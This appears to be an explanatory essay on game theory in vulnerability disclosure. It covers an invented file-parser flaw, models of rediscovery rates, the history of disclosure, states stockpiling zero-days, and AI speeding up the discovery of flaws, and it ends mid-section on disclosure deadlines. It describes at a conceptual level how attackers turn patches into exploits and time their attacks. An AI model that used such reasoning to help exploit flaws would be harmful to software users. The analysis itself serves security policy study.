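# Game-theoretic reasoning about publishing attacks and defences in information security

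## What gets published in information security, and the case for publishing it

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker can use to make the system do something its owner forbids. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about such flaws, including the companies that make the software, the organisations that run it, or the public. Whoever discovers a vulnerability has to decide whether to tell anyone, and if so whom, when and how much. People who work out a way to detect attacks face the same decision, since attackers can read what they publish. Many security researchers hold that publication helps defenders more than attackers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to write that argument down and identify its assumptions.

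### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

In an invented case, fifty million computers run Parcel, a program that opens compressed files. A software tester named Dunn notices that a compressed file can misstate the length of its contents. Parcel does not check the length, so it writes past the end of the memory set aside for the contents. Anyone who carefully builds such a file and gets a victim to open it can run commands on the victim's computer.

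Dunn is the finder, the person or organisation that discovers an attack or builds a detection method and must decide what to do with it. Her first test file only makes Parcel crash. Researchers call such a file a proof of concept, because it demonstrates the flaw and does little else. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the vulnerability. Here it would be a file that opens normally and quietly installs a program the attacker chose.

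The next steps are fairly standard, and *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides them into phases. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has helped finders and software makers deal with each other since 1988. Dunn reports the flaw to Parcel's maker, the vendor. Within a week an engineer there reproduces the crash and ranks the report against the others waiting. By day 40 the vendor has written and tested a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and releases it with a public notice.

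Once released, a patch protects only those who install it. Half of Parcel's users might do so in a week. A hospital that tests every update first might need three months, and some machines will never get the patch. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) now treats zero as a reasonable if imperfect estimate of the time attackers need to turn a patch into an exploit. Silvanovich was writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software.

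Another party may independently find the same flaw at any point, which is called rediscovery. If that party is hostile and no patch exists yet, Parcel's users face a zero-day.

Dunn could publish on any of these days, or never. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) lists ordinary reasons for doing nothing, such as a product that has reached the end of its life. In full disclosure, she would publish at once, without waiting for a patch. In coordinated disclosure, she would tell the vendor privately first and publish after a patch or a deadline. If a dozen other companies have built Parcel's code into their own products, they may all need time to prepare and will want an embargo, an agreement among the informed parties to stay silent until a set time.

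### Five things to publish

Dunn has several things she could release separately, and they help attackers and defenders by different amounts.

The smallest is the fact that the flaw exists. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing, about a week after each report, who had received it, which product it concerned and the deadline. Willis (2025), introducing the trial, called such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". One entry on Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list shows only that the team reported something in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. A similar notice about Parcel would let the hospital plan for an update, while an attacker would learn at most that Parcel is worth examining.

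Technical details also include the unchecked length and the routine that fails to check it. An administrator can use these to block suspicious files, but a skilled attacker can use them to start writing an exploit. Finders sometimes compromise with what CERT/CC, in *Disclosure Choices*, describes as "limited disclosure". They release enough for users to protect themselves and withhold the code or the finer details to slow exploit writers down.

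Working exploit code saves an attacker the work of writing it. It also lets a hospital's staff test whether their own machines are vulnerable to the attack, which a written description may not let them do.

Dunn might instead publish a detection rule, a written pattern or trained classifier that flags an attack in progress. For Parcel, a one-line rule could flag any compressed file whose stated length differs from its real one. This helps people who cannot patch yet. But the rule also reveals most of the flaw, and an attacker who has read it can look for a malicious file that it misses. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

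The last item is the design of the defended system, such as Parcel's source code or the layout of a bank's mail filters, which need not involve any known flaw. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) treats openness as a separate choice, in a model where closed systems are harder to examine than open ones.

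### The flaw as a game

In game theory, a game has players, who choose among actions, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good or bad each combination of choices is for each player. The players here are Dunn, the vendor, Parcel's users and the attackers. It is simplest to begin with Dunn and the vendor. The vendor can fix the flaw promptly or wait. If no patch appears, Dunn can keep quiet or publish on a date she has named. The figures below are invented and rate how bad each outcome is for each player, so lower is better. Dunn cares only about harm to users.

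| | Dunn keeps quiet if there is no patch | Dunn publishes if there is no patch |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixes promptly | vendor 5, users 0 | vendor 5, users 0 |
| Vendor waits | vendor 2, users 8 | vendor 20, users 12 |

The vendor loses only 2 by waiting in silence because a secret flaw mostly harms other people. In Nizovtsev and Thursby's *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, vendors likewise weigh the fixed cost of producing a patch against the reputation they lose with each successful attack. Real finders are more self-interested than Dunn. *Vulnerability Game Theory*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog written around the launch of Windows Vista, describes their selfish options. In the post, a researcher with one flaw publishes it before somebody else finds it. A researcher with a few flaws holds them back to measure how quickly others find the same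 ones. A researcher who has many and hopes to sell them releases a working exploit as an advertisement.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. One equilibrium here is for the vendor to wait and Dunn to keep quiet. If only the vendor changes strategy, its cost rises from 2 to 5, and if only Dunn does, harm to users rises from 8 to 12. Neither therefore has a reason to change, although a prompt fix would prevent all harm to users. Strategies can also involve chance. In Nizovtsev and Thursby's model, well-meaning finders can reach a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each discloses with some probability between zero and one.

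In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains, the other loses. An attacker with a Parcel exploit and the owner of an unpatched computer are nearly in this position. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a study of when to release AI models, describes earlier work that modelled finding, exploiting and patching flaws as a two-player zero-sum game. The game between Dunn and the vendor is not zero-sum. Moving from waiting to fixing leaves the vendor 3 worse off and the users 8 better off, so cooperation or pressure can produce a net gain.

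Pressure on the vendor can be modelled as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the others respond to it. Suppose Dunn can bind herself in advance to publish on the named day. The vendor then compares 5 with 20 and fixes the flaw. Dunn does better by committing, even though publishing would be the worse choice for users if the day came with no patch. Making the commitment credible is difficult, because a vendor that has seen the table knows that Dunn would rather keep quiet when the day arrives, and may wait. Many defences have the same structure. In the Stackelberg security games that *The Oracle's Gambit* discusses, the defender commits first and the attacker picks the best reply.

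Dunn can make her threat credible by playing more than once. In a repeated game, the same players meet again, and what they do now affects what the others expect later. Carrying out the threat leaves Parcel's users 4 worse off this time, but 8 better off for every later flaw that the vendor fixes because it now takes her dates seriously.

### From closed lists to deadlines

The debate over publishing security flaws is older than computers. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* starts with an 1853 treatise on locks, which argued that honest discussion of their weaknesses served the public. In the early days of computing, people usually kept flaws secret. From 1989, a closed mailing list called Zardoz circulated news of flaws among selected experts, some of whom would only hint at what they had found. People outside such circles who found flaws wrote to the companies and, according to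 CSO Magazine (2005), often got no reply, "not even a 'thank you'".

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list, on 5 November 1993. Goerzen and Coleman recount in *From subversives to CEOs* that CERT/CC was then issuing vague advisories, while anyone could post to Bugtraq, which at first had no moderator. A year later Chasin (1994), in *FROM THE MODERATOR*, reminded some 2,000 members that the list existed for detailed discussion of what security holes were, how to exploit them and how to fix them. Members were already thinking strategically about disclosure. Miller (1994), in a message to the list, preferred the hacker group 8lgm to CERT/CC because 8lgm posed "a credible threat for near term disclosure", whereas a report to CERT/CC did nothing to motivate vendors.

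Microsoft became the main target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords from a Windows NT machine. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw. Years of embarrassment followed. Goerzen and Coleman write that by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft went on to hire some of its critics.

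Publishing flaws also had its critics. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called it "information anarchy", according to the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001). A writer at CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argued that people who publish flaws to force a fix often damage the public's security, but also warned vendors not to rely on secrecy as their main protection.

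The compromise was to warn the vendor first and publish later. RFPolicy, a set of guidelines posted to Bugtraq in 2000, gave vendors five working days to answer a report before the finder could go public. Companies called this approach "responsible disclosure" until 2010, when Microsoft replaced the loaded word "responsible" with "coordinated". Project Zero, founded in 2014, made a 90-day deadline familiar. In November 2026, Silvanovich announced that the team's limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the AI company's deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Both organisations say they shortened their deadlines because AI models have made rediscovery more likely. How shorter deadlines affect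 defenders will depend partly on the capability gap, which is the difference between the AI capability available to defenders and that available to attackers at a given moment.

### Five premises

Much of the case for publishing comes from professional red teams, who test systems by attacking them with permission, and blue teams, who defend them. The case rests on five premises. The first is about the harm publication does, and the rest are about its benefits. If attackers would learn of every attack anyway, a small benefit is enough to justify publishing; otherwise, the benefits have to outweigh some real help to attackers. All five premises are empirical claims, and any of them could be true for one kind of system and false for another.

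1. Attackers will learn of the attack anyway. Somebody hostile may already have Parcel's flaw, may stumble on it next month, or may work it out from the patch. Rauch (1999), in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, wrote that exploits often sat in attackers' hands for months or even years before anyone told the vendor. Google Project Zero (2019) likewise cites the overlap between its own finds and those of attackers as a reason for having deadlines. The thing to measure is how often a hostile party rediscovers a flaw during the time it would otherwise have stayed secret.

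2. Defenders can act on what they are told. Advocates of full disclosure make a strong version of this claim, which Nizovtsev and Thursby set out: installations differ so much that a bare announcement is useless to many users, who need complete information to protect themselves. The doubt is about time. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) points out that defenders are already busy with alerts and incidents, and may move much more slowly than attackers. A test would count the machines that owners have patched or shielded at each date after publication, and compare that with what happens after a quiet fix.

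3. Vendors fix faster under pressure. Schneier, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, argues from economics. Flaws hurt users far more than they hurt the vendor, so the vendor treats them as a public relations problem, and publication makes that problem worse. When he had earlier called full disclosure the only thing that forces vendors to act, a writer on the Shostack + Friends Blog, in *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), objected that the threat of it does the work. These are different hypotheses. If the threat is enough, finders need to carry it out only often enough to be believed. Repair times with and without a deadline, for comparable flaws, would bear on both.

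4. Public scrutiny produces better defences. The benefit here reaches beyond Parcel, to every program with a similar mistake in it. Rauch's example was the buffer overrun, the family to which Parcel's flaw belongs. Once programmers had picked the published cases apart, he wrote, new exploits of this type fell from ten a week to a trickle. He was writing less than two years before Code Red, a worm that used just such a flaw and, by the figures Duo gives, reached 359,104 machines in under 14 hours, so his trickle is weak evidence. Google Project Zero makes the claim in a more careful form, that published details feed long-term work on removing whole classes of bug. The premise predicts that a class becomes rarer after researchers discuss it openly, and by more than it would have anyway.

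5. Practising against real attacks trains defenders. In 1993 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published a paper called "Improving the security of your site by breaking into it", and announced a scanner that would let anyone try. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure* describes it as a turning point in a field that had mostly preferred secret fixes. A blue team that has watched a Parcel exploit run on its own test machines knows what traces the attack leaves, and its red team needs a real exploit to put on the demonstration. The measure is whether teams that train on published attacks go on to catch more intrusions than teams that do not, including intrusions by methods nobody has published.

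## Weighing publication against silence

The case for publishing assumes that attackers will learn of the attack anyway, so it depends heavily on how soon they would. Dunn gives away almost nothing by publishing Parcel's flaw if somebody hostile would find it next week, but publishing creates most of the danger if nobody would find it for twenty years. Suppose she can only tell everyone or tell nobody, not even the vendor.

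In the mailing-list thread *Is finding security holes a good idea*, Rescorla (2004) made the case for silence. When a well-meaning researcher finds a bug and tells nobody, "there's no reason to believe it will result in any intrusions". Attackers have to know of a bug before they can use it, and they can learn of it by rediscovering it or by reading about it once somebody discloses it.

### Days in attackers' hands

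An invented model is enough to compare Dunn's options. Suppose attackers rediscover the flaw at a rate of r per year, with the same chance every day. At r = 2 they need six months on average, and at r = 0.06 nearly seventeen years. Suppose also that if Dunn stays silent, the flaw survives for T years, until Parcel's maker happens to rewrite that part of the program. The harm from silence is then the length of time attackers can expect to have the flaw before the rewrite.

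To work it out, take any moment t years after Dunn's discovery. The chance that attackers still lack the flaw is e^(−rt), so the chance that they have it is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that chance over every moment from the start until T gives the expected time in attackers' hands:

T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

The part after the minus sign is the expected period of secrecy. When rT is small, the whole formula is roughly rT²/2. A flaw that lasts twice as long therefore does about four times as much harm, because attackers have longer to find it and longer to use it afterwards.

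| Rediscovery rate r | Chance that attackers find the flaw within a year | Cost of silence if the flaw lives 1 year | Cost of silence if it lives 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6% | 11 days | 248 days |
| 0.2 | 18% | 34 days | 671 days |
| 1 | 63% | 134 days | 1,462 days |
| 2 | 86% | 207 days | 1,643 days |

Suppose users take 30 days on average to install the patch. If Dunn publishes, attackers have the flaw for that time. For a flaw that would otherwise live one year, silence gives attackers the same expected time with it when r is about 0.17, which is a 16% chance of rediscovery within the year. She should publish only if r is higher than that.

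Publication also reveals the flaw to people who would never have found it. If this makes five times as many attackers able to use it, 30 days of exposure do as much harm as 150 days would otherwise, and the break-even r rises to about 1.2. Publishing would then make sense only if attackers were more likely than not to find the flaw within the year.

The table shows how much the decision depends on T. At r = 0.06, Dunn should keep quiet about a flaw that will last one year, because the loss from silence is 11 days, less than the 30-day loss from publishing. If Parcel's code will stay in use for five years, the loss from silence is 248 days and she should publish, even allowing for the extra attackers. At that 30-day loss from publishing, the answer changes when the flaw's life passes about 20 months. People who argue about rediscovery rates seldom mention that a low r is a case for silence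 only if something else will remove the flaw fairly soon.

Thirty days may be too optimistic an estimate of patching time. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) gives 243 days as the average time organisations take to patch, and three hours as the gap between a flaw's disclosure and the first confirmed attack, down from ten months five years earlier. Using 243 days in the model instead of 30 raises the break-even r for a one-year flaw to about 2.8, before counting any extra attackers. An average over all flaws probably overstates the delay for a serious one in a popular program, but a finder has a much better excuse for silence when users patch slowly than when they patch in a week.

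### What the formula leaves out

Honest testers may also find the flaw and get it fixed. *Games of Timing for Security in Dynamic Environments*, by Johnson, Laszka and Grossklags, includes this possibility in a game between one attacker and one defender. A vulnerability the attacker holds is still usable after τ years with probability e^(−λτ), because defenders find such flaws by chance at a rate of λ per year.

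Adding fast honest finders to Dunn's problem mostly weakens the case for silence, because the secret will not last. If attackers and honest finders each find the flaw at a rate of 2 per year, and repair is instant, honest finders reduce the harm from a year of silence from 207 days to 68. But repair takes time, so an honest finder's report starts the same race between patch and exploit that Dunn would have started by publishing. There is an 86% chance of such a report within the year. Adding 86% of the harm from publication to the 68 days brings the total for silence to 94 days, against 30 for publishing now. With five times as many attackers, the totals are 198 days for silence and 150 for publishing.

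Treating r as constant is also a simplification. Someone will find the easy flaws within weeks, but others take a rare combination of skill and patience to find. Dunn has a little evidence that hers is the easy kind, because she found it with an ordinary test file that others could also use. If finding it had taken her a year and a method she invented, she could reasonably assume a lower r, at least until she described the method to anyone.

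The harm attackers do with a flaw in one day also varies. A spy who alone has found the flaw may use it against a dozen people and take care not to be noticed. Criminals who read about it may send the malicious file to every address they have. The multiplier of five represents this difference, but it is an assumption rather than a measurement.

The formula also leaves out two benefits of publication, the pressure it puts on vendors and what other programmers learn from the flaw. If Dunn's report leads ten other companies to check the lengths in their own file formats, publishing may be right even where the formula's result is against it.

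Some later events would suggest that Dunn chose badly. If she stays silent and a stranger reports the same unchecked length a month later, or a victim's old mail is found to contain a malformed Parcel file, her estimate of r was probably too low. If she publishes and half the hospitals are still unpatched when criminal attacks begin, she underestimated the exposure. But one such event is weak evidence, because at r = 0.06 about one unpublished flaw in seventeen is rediscovered within a year, even when silence was the better choice.

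### How often people find the same flaw

Rescorla thought r was small. His 2005 paper, which shares its title with the mailing-list thread, looked for signs that bug hunters were using up the supply of flaws, as they would if r were large. If attackers find 20 flaws a year at random in a program that contains 1,000, each flaw has an r of about 0.02. If the program contains only 50, r is about 0.4, and the supply will soon shrink noticeably.

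According to Johnson and colleagues, Rescorla studied 1,675 vulnerabilities in ICAT, a public database, and found very weak evidence of depletion or none. He concluded only that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery over long periods. This does not establish that the rate was constant, still less that any particular flaw is safe.

The argument also assumes that finders draw flaws at random. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on the mailing list that, in his long experience, the bugs one person finds are the ones others are likely to find. Rescorla replied that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not been studied enough. If Simon was right, people might keep finding the same few dozen of a program's thousands of flaws and never find the rest, so the total number of flaws would be a poor guide to r.

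Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) challenged the finding about depletion with data from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers concentrate on security. Reports of flaws in OpenBSD did seem to be declining. A year later, Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis in *Milk or Wine* on a larger dataset, covering seven and a half years and fifteen versions of the system. Reports of flaws in the oldest code were still declining, but the decline started later and was slower than Ozment had first estimated. The median flaw in that code had lasted at least 2.6 years.

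So hunting can use up the flaws in stable code, at least in a project as careful as OpenBSD. This makes a negligible r harder to believe but doesn't give its value. Estimating r requires counting collisions, as Ozment did with vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft from 2002 to 2004. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia write in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us* that about 8% of these were reported a second time before Microsoft disclosed them.

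Herr, Schneier and Morris made a larger count in *Taking Stock* (2017). They collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities from the records of widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, and looked for duplicate reports. In the July 2017 version, 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities had at least two independent finders within a year. A later revision had largely similar results.

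*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research institute RAND, studied data on more than 200 exploits from a private group that had built them between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws had become public. After one year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. The average flaw stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years.

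These percentages must be converted to annual rates before they can go into the model. If a share s of flaws has a second finder after t years, and r is constant, then r = −ln(1 − s) / t. This gives about 0.06 per year for RAND's figure and 0.16 to 0.22 for the one in *Taking Stock*. For a flaw with one year to live and 30 days of exposure after publication, silence is therefore the better choice at RAND's rate, while the range in *Taking Stock* spans the break-even point.

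Ozment's 8% is harder to convert because it covers however long Microsoft kept each report private. If that averaged six months, r was about 0.17, and if it averaged 90 days, r was about 0.34. Ozment's figure looks close to RAND's but could therefore represent a rate several times higher.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the flaws each study sampled. A group that sells exploits has a strong incentive to choose flaws that others will miss, since an exploit loses its value when somebody reports the flaw it uses. Browsers attract many testers who are paid per bug, and many of them run the same fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. A dozen people may find the same shallow browser bug within a month. Averaging bugs like this with flaws from a private exploit collection would produce a number that doesn't describe either group.

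A more serious problem is that none of the studies measures how often an attacker finds a flaw that Dunn has already found. Ozment and *Taking Stock* measured how often one honest reporter duplicates another, but attackers do not report the flaws they find. RAND measured how often the public discovers a flaw that an attacker already holds. Two intelligence services could have held the same flaw for years without RAND's method registering a collision. Johnson and colleagues remark that statistical evidence on how often defenders and attackers discover the same vulnerabilities is lacking, and that this is unsurprising.

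Even if RAND's figure of 6.9 years is accurate, it supports silence less than its size suggests. A flaw that stays hidden that long has a large T, well above the value at which publication becomes the better choice in the model.

### Rediscovery by machine

All of these estimates predate language models that can search code for flaws. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that vendors no longer have the reasons they once had to give finders' reports special treatment. Valsorda, a former lead of the Go programming language's security team, had told new members that reports deserved this treatment because finders offered rare insight and kept it confidential. Now attackers don't have to wait for a disclosure, because "they can ask their own LLM". Project Zero and Anthropic gave much the same reason for shortening their deadlines.

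This is a stronger claim about r than it looks. Suppose Parcel's vendor needs 30 days to prepare a patch and Dunn keeps quiet for that long. Even at r = 2, attackers would have the flaw for only about 2.3 of those days on average. For that average to reach half the month, r would need to be about 19, or one rediscovery every 19 days. That rate is easy to believe for a mistake that every current model flags on its first pass through public source code, but much harder to believe for every flaw that a good researcher reports.

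Maintainers do see more collisions. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) list duplicate reports among the burdens of running curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. The duplicates arise because more than one person runs the same tools. The overlap is again between people who report what they find. Curl is also among the most closely examined programs in the world, so its remaining vulnerabilities may not resemble Parcel's.

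Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, reports that Google's Threat Intelligence Group confirmed with high confidence that attackers used an AI model to discover and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication. The newsletter calls this the first documented case of its kind. The double discovery of the PHP flaws in 2026 is another striking case, but a list of cases can't show how often double discovery happens, because it leaves out the flaws that a second party looked for and missed.

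According to the same newsletter, a firm called Rival Security found that one celebrated discovery by Anthropic's Mythos model was a known vulnerability that was already in its training data. A study that counted recall of a published flaw as independent rediscovery would overstate r for flaws that are still secret.

Google's figures for 2026 suggest that AI may have changed the risk of publishing more than the risk of staying silent. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company's researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers attribute the increase to the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think attackers may find it easier to use AI on patches, announcements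 and proof-of-concept code than to discover flaws from scratch.

If they are right, publishing and silence have both become more harmful. However, some of the figures conflict. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks the time from disclosure to first attack, recorded an average of minus eight hours on 23 July 2026, down from 21.5 days in 2025. The article infers that most of the flaws tracked are zero-days, but a few flaws that attackers used long before disclosure could also pull the average below zero.

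None of this yields a value for r, but a direct test would not be hard to design. Vendors could take a batch of flaws they know about but have not yet fixed, give the same software to several teams with different models and no access to the reports, and count how many of the flaws each team finds in a month. Vendors have a strong interest in the answer because they would learn how long they can safely take over a patch.

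### When the finder wants to attack

Dunn wants to protect Parcel's users. A government that finds a flaw may want to protect them too, but also to break into some of their computers. For that government, silence has a benefit to weigh against its harm, because it can use a secret flaw to carry out attacks.

Moore and colleagues model the choice as a game between two rival states whose networks run the same software. A state that finds a flaw can stockpile it for a future attack or defend by telling the vendor. Moore and colleagues assume the vendor then fixes the flaw at once for both sides, so a state that defends can no longer use the flaw to attack and protects its rival too. Neither state knows whether the other found the flaw first.

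If only one state holds a flaw, it gains 1 and its rival loses 1. Each state also loses δ, a number between 0 and 1, while the flaw stays unfixed, because criminals and others can exploit it. If both states stockpile the same flaw, their advantages cancel out and each ends up with −δ. The first state's skill at finding flaws is p, and the two states are evenly matched when p is 0.5.

In this example, the states are evenly matched and δ is 0.2. If state A stockpiles while B always defends, A is the sole holder only when it finds the flaw first and B does not find it again. That happens a quarter of the time and is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so A's expected payoff is 0.2. The table below shows the payoffs for all combinations, calculated in the same way, with A's payoff first and higher numbers being better.

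| | B defends | B stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| A defends | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| A stockpiles | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

A and B each do better by stockpiling, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up at −0.2, although both would be better off at 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave both players worse off.

Against a rival who always defends, stockpiling yields p²(1 − δ) and defending yields nothing. Stockpiling is therefore better for every δ below 1, as long as the state has some chance of finding flaws. Mutual defence is an equilibrium only if the harm from crime alone wipes out the weapon's entire value. A state that faces a committed defender and holds a flaw that is still unpatched can infer that its rival has not found it, so it seems to lose nothing by keeping the flaw. At worst, the rival finds it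 later and has it fixed.

A higher δ helps somewhat. For evenly matched states, the threshold is δ = 1/3. At δ = 0.5, a state facing a stockpiler loses 0.5 if it also stockpiles but only 0.375 if it defends, so one state will defend while the other stockpiles. When the states are unequal, Moore and colleagues expect the weaker one to defend.

In their other game, states attack with flaws instead of hoarding them. The state that attacks first gains 1 and its victim loses 1. If both states have the flaw, state 1 attacks before state 2 with probability q. Mutual defence is never an equilibrium in this game. If q is above 0.5, so that state 1 expects to be faster, it always attacks, however skilled its opponent is.

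Moore and colleagues then let rediscovery vary separately from skill. Their r is the probability that the second state ever finds the same flaw, not a yearly rate as in Dunn's problem. For evenly matched states, their payoffs imply that both will stockpile as long as δ is below (1 − r)/(1 + r). With r at 0.1, close to Ozment's figure for Microsoft, that limit is about 0.82, so states would tolerate a lot of crime to keep their stockpiles. With r at 0.9, the limit is about 0.05, so a state that expects its rival to find nearly everything it finds has almost no reason to stockpile.

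By this reasoning, AI should empty the stockpiles, a possibility Ofonagoro (2026) describes in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. But the holder of an exploit that may soon lose its value can either disclose the flaw or, as IT Brief New Zealand points out, use it quickly before someone else finds it. Johnson and colleagues discuss the opposite temptation, which is to wait. Security professionals expected attackers to save up flaws in Windows XP until Microsoft stopped supporting it in April 2014. Waiting is worthwhile only if the flaw is likely to remain usable. Faster rediscovery could therefore shrink stockpiles while increasing attacks.

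*Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes AI tools for finding flaws emerging in both the United States and China. In the stockpiling game, closely matched rivals are the least likely to disclose. If AI makes the two countries' skills more equal, it gives them more reason to hoard flaws, even though faster rediscovery reduces that incentive.

Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, in *How Shall We Play a Game*, object that these games allow each state only one move. Real states can patch some machines, attack others and change their minds. Their own model has many rounds. A state that attacks risks having its exploit captured and used against others, which they call ricocheting, and a state that releases a patch lets its rival work backwards from the patch to the flaw.

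In one example, the best strategy for both sides is to disclose and patch, which Moore and colleagues' attack game rules out. This requires a state to be fast at both patching and reusing captured exploits. A state that is fast at only one may still be attacked. In other situations, a state does best to patch its own machines first and then attack those its rival has not yet patched. A government that discloses a flaw can therefore still use it against a rival that is slow to install the fix.

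### The American process

In the United States, executive branch agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide together whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it for future use. According to *On VEP*, an article from Columbia University, the public first learned of the process from a 2014 government blog post prompted by Heartbleed, a serious flaw that the National Security Agency (NSA) had apparently not known about. More details came out after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

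According to Bao and colleagues, NSA analysts consider, among other things, the risk to national security if a flaw stays unpatched, and the chances that somebody else will exploit it or rediscover it. These factors roughly correspond to δ and r in the stockpiling game, though the analysts estimate them by hand for each flaw.

In the stockpiling game of Moore and colleagues, the stronger side is the last to give up its weapons, and they thought the United States probably had the edge in skill over Russia. The US government's account does not fit this very well, since the NSA has stated that it discloses 91% of the zero-days it discovers. Fortune (2016) reported a talk in which Healey, relying on interviews, public documents and budgets, estimated the NSA's stockpile at only dozens of flaws. Most of the audience had guessed hundreds.

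One explanation is that δ differs from flaw to flaw. The United States depends heavily on commercial software, and for most flaws the damage at home may well exceed the value of one more way into a foreign network. The game applies to each flaw separately, so a state can disclose nine flaws and keep a tenth. But the 91% measures only the number of flaws disclosed, so it could consist largely of flaws nobody wanted, and the remaining 9% could include all the best weapons. Bao and colleagues add that the NSA did not say whether it had exploited any of the disclosed flaws first. Outsiders also cannot check the figure. In *To Patch or Not to Patch*, Kenway and Garcia (2021) criticise the process for lacking accountability, transparency and public trust.

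The process faced its biggest test in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Healey, in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, notes that the tools exposed flaws in security products that protect American companies and critical infrastructure, and asks whether the NSA should have told vendors such as Cisco. Theft gives adversaries a flaw just as rediscovery does, so an agency that estimates r only from the chance of independent discovery will set it too low. A large stockpile increases the potential damage because one thief can take all of it.

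*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities requires changes to the process. Healey and Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted the vendor to know, so the conflict between attack and defence existed within the NSA as well as between agencies.

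The game-theoretic models support the case for change on at least two grounds. First, the harm from a retained flaw rises with r and with roughly the square of the time the agency keeps it. A decision to retain a flaw that was right when only a handful of people could have found it may be wrong once any competent group can run an AI model over the same code. Agencies would need to reopen old decisions as AI models improve, and to give every new decision an early expiry date. Second, a committee can deliberate over dozens of flaws but hardly over thousands, so it will need a default. With r rising, the sensible default is to disclose unless there is a special reason to keep a flaw.

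However, if nobody can act on a disclosure, it is worth less than in the stockpiling game, where the vendor repairs every flaw immediately. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* points to unsupported legacy systems, which may never be patched. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, complains that the executive order on AI and security of 2 June 2026 sets out how the government should benchmark machine-found vulnerabilities but not how defenders should learn of them.

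Six weeks later the administration announced Gold Eagle. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026) describes it as an initiative in which government and industry coordinate to find and fix vulnerabilities. If it shortens the wait for repairs, it will strengthen the case for disclosing the vulnerabilities that agencies now keep secret. If reports pile up with vendors, each new disclosure will lengthen the queue, and officials who want to keep a flaw secret can argue, with some justice, that telling the vendor would not have protected anyone yet.

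## Setting the deadline for disclosure

Telling Parcel's vendor about the flaw protects nobody until the vendor fixes it. Dunn can press the vendor to act by committing to publish on a set date. In the earlier game, the vendor could only fix the flaw promptly or wait, but real vendors can choose from many dates to release a patch, and finders can choose from many dates to publish. A deadline that is too late lets the vendor delay the fix, while one that is too early reveals the flaw to attackers before a patch exists.

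### A coordinator and a slow vendor

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model the choice of deadline as a Stackelberg game. A coordinator acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, moves first by setting a protected period during which it will keep the flaw secret. The vendor then chooses when to release a patch. Patching faster costs more because engineers must drop other work. The vendor pays the full cost of patching faster but bears only part of its users' losses, so it typically patches later than would be best for society as a whole. The coordinator can shorten the protected period to push the vendor to patch sooner.

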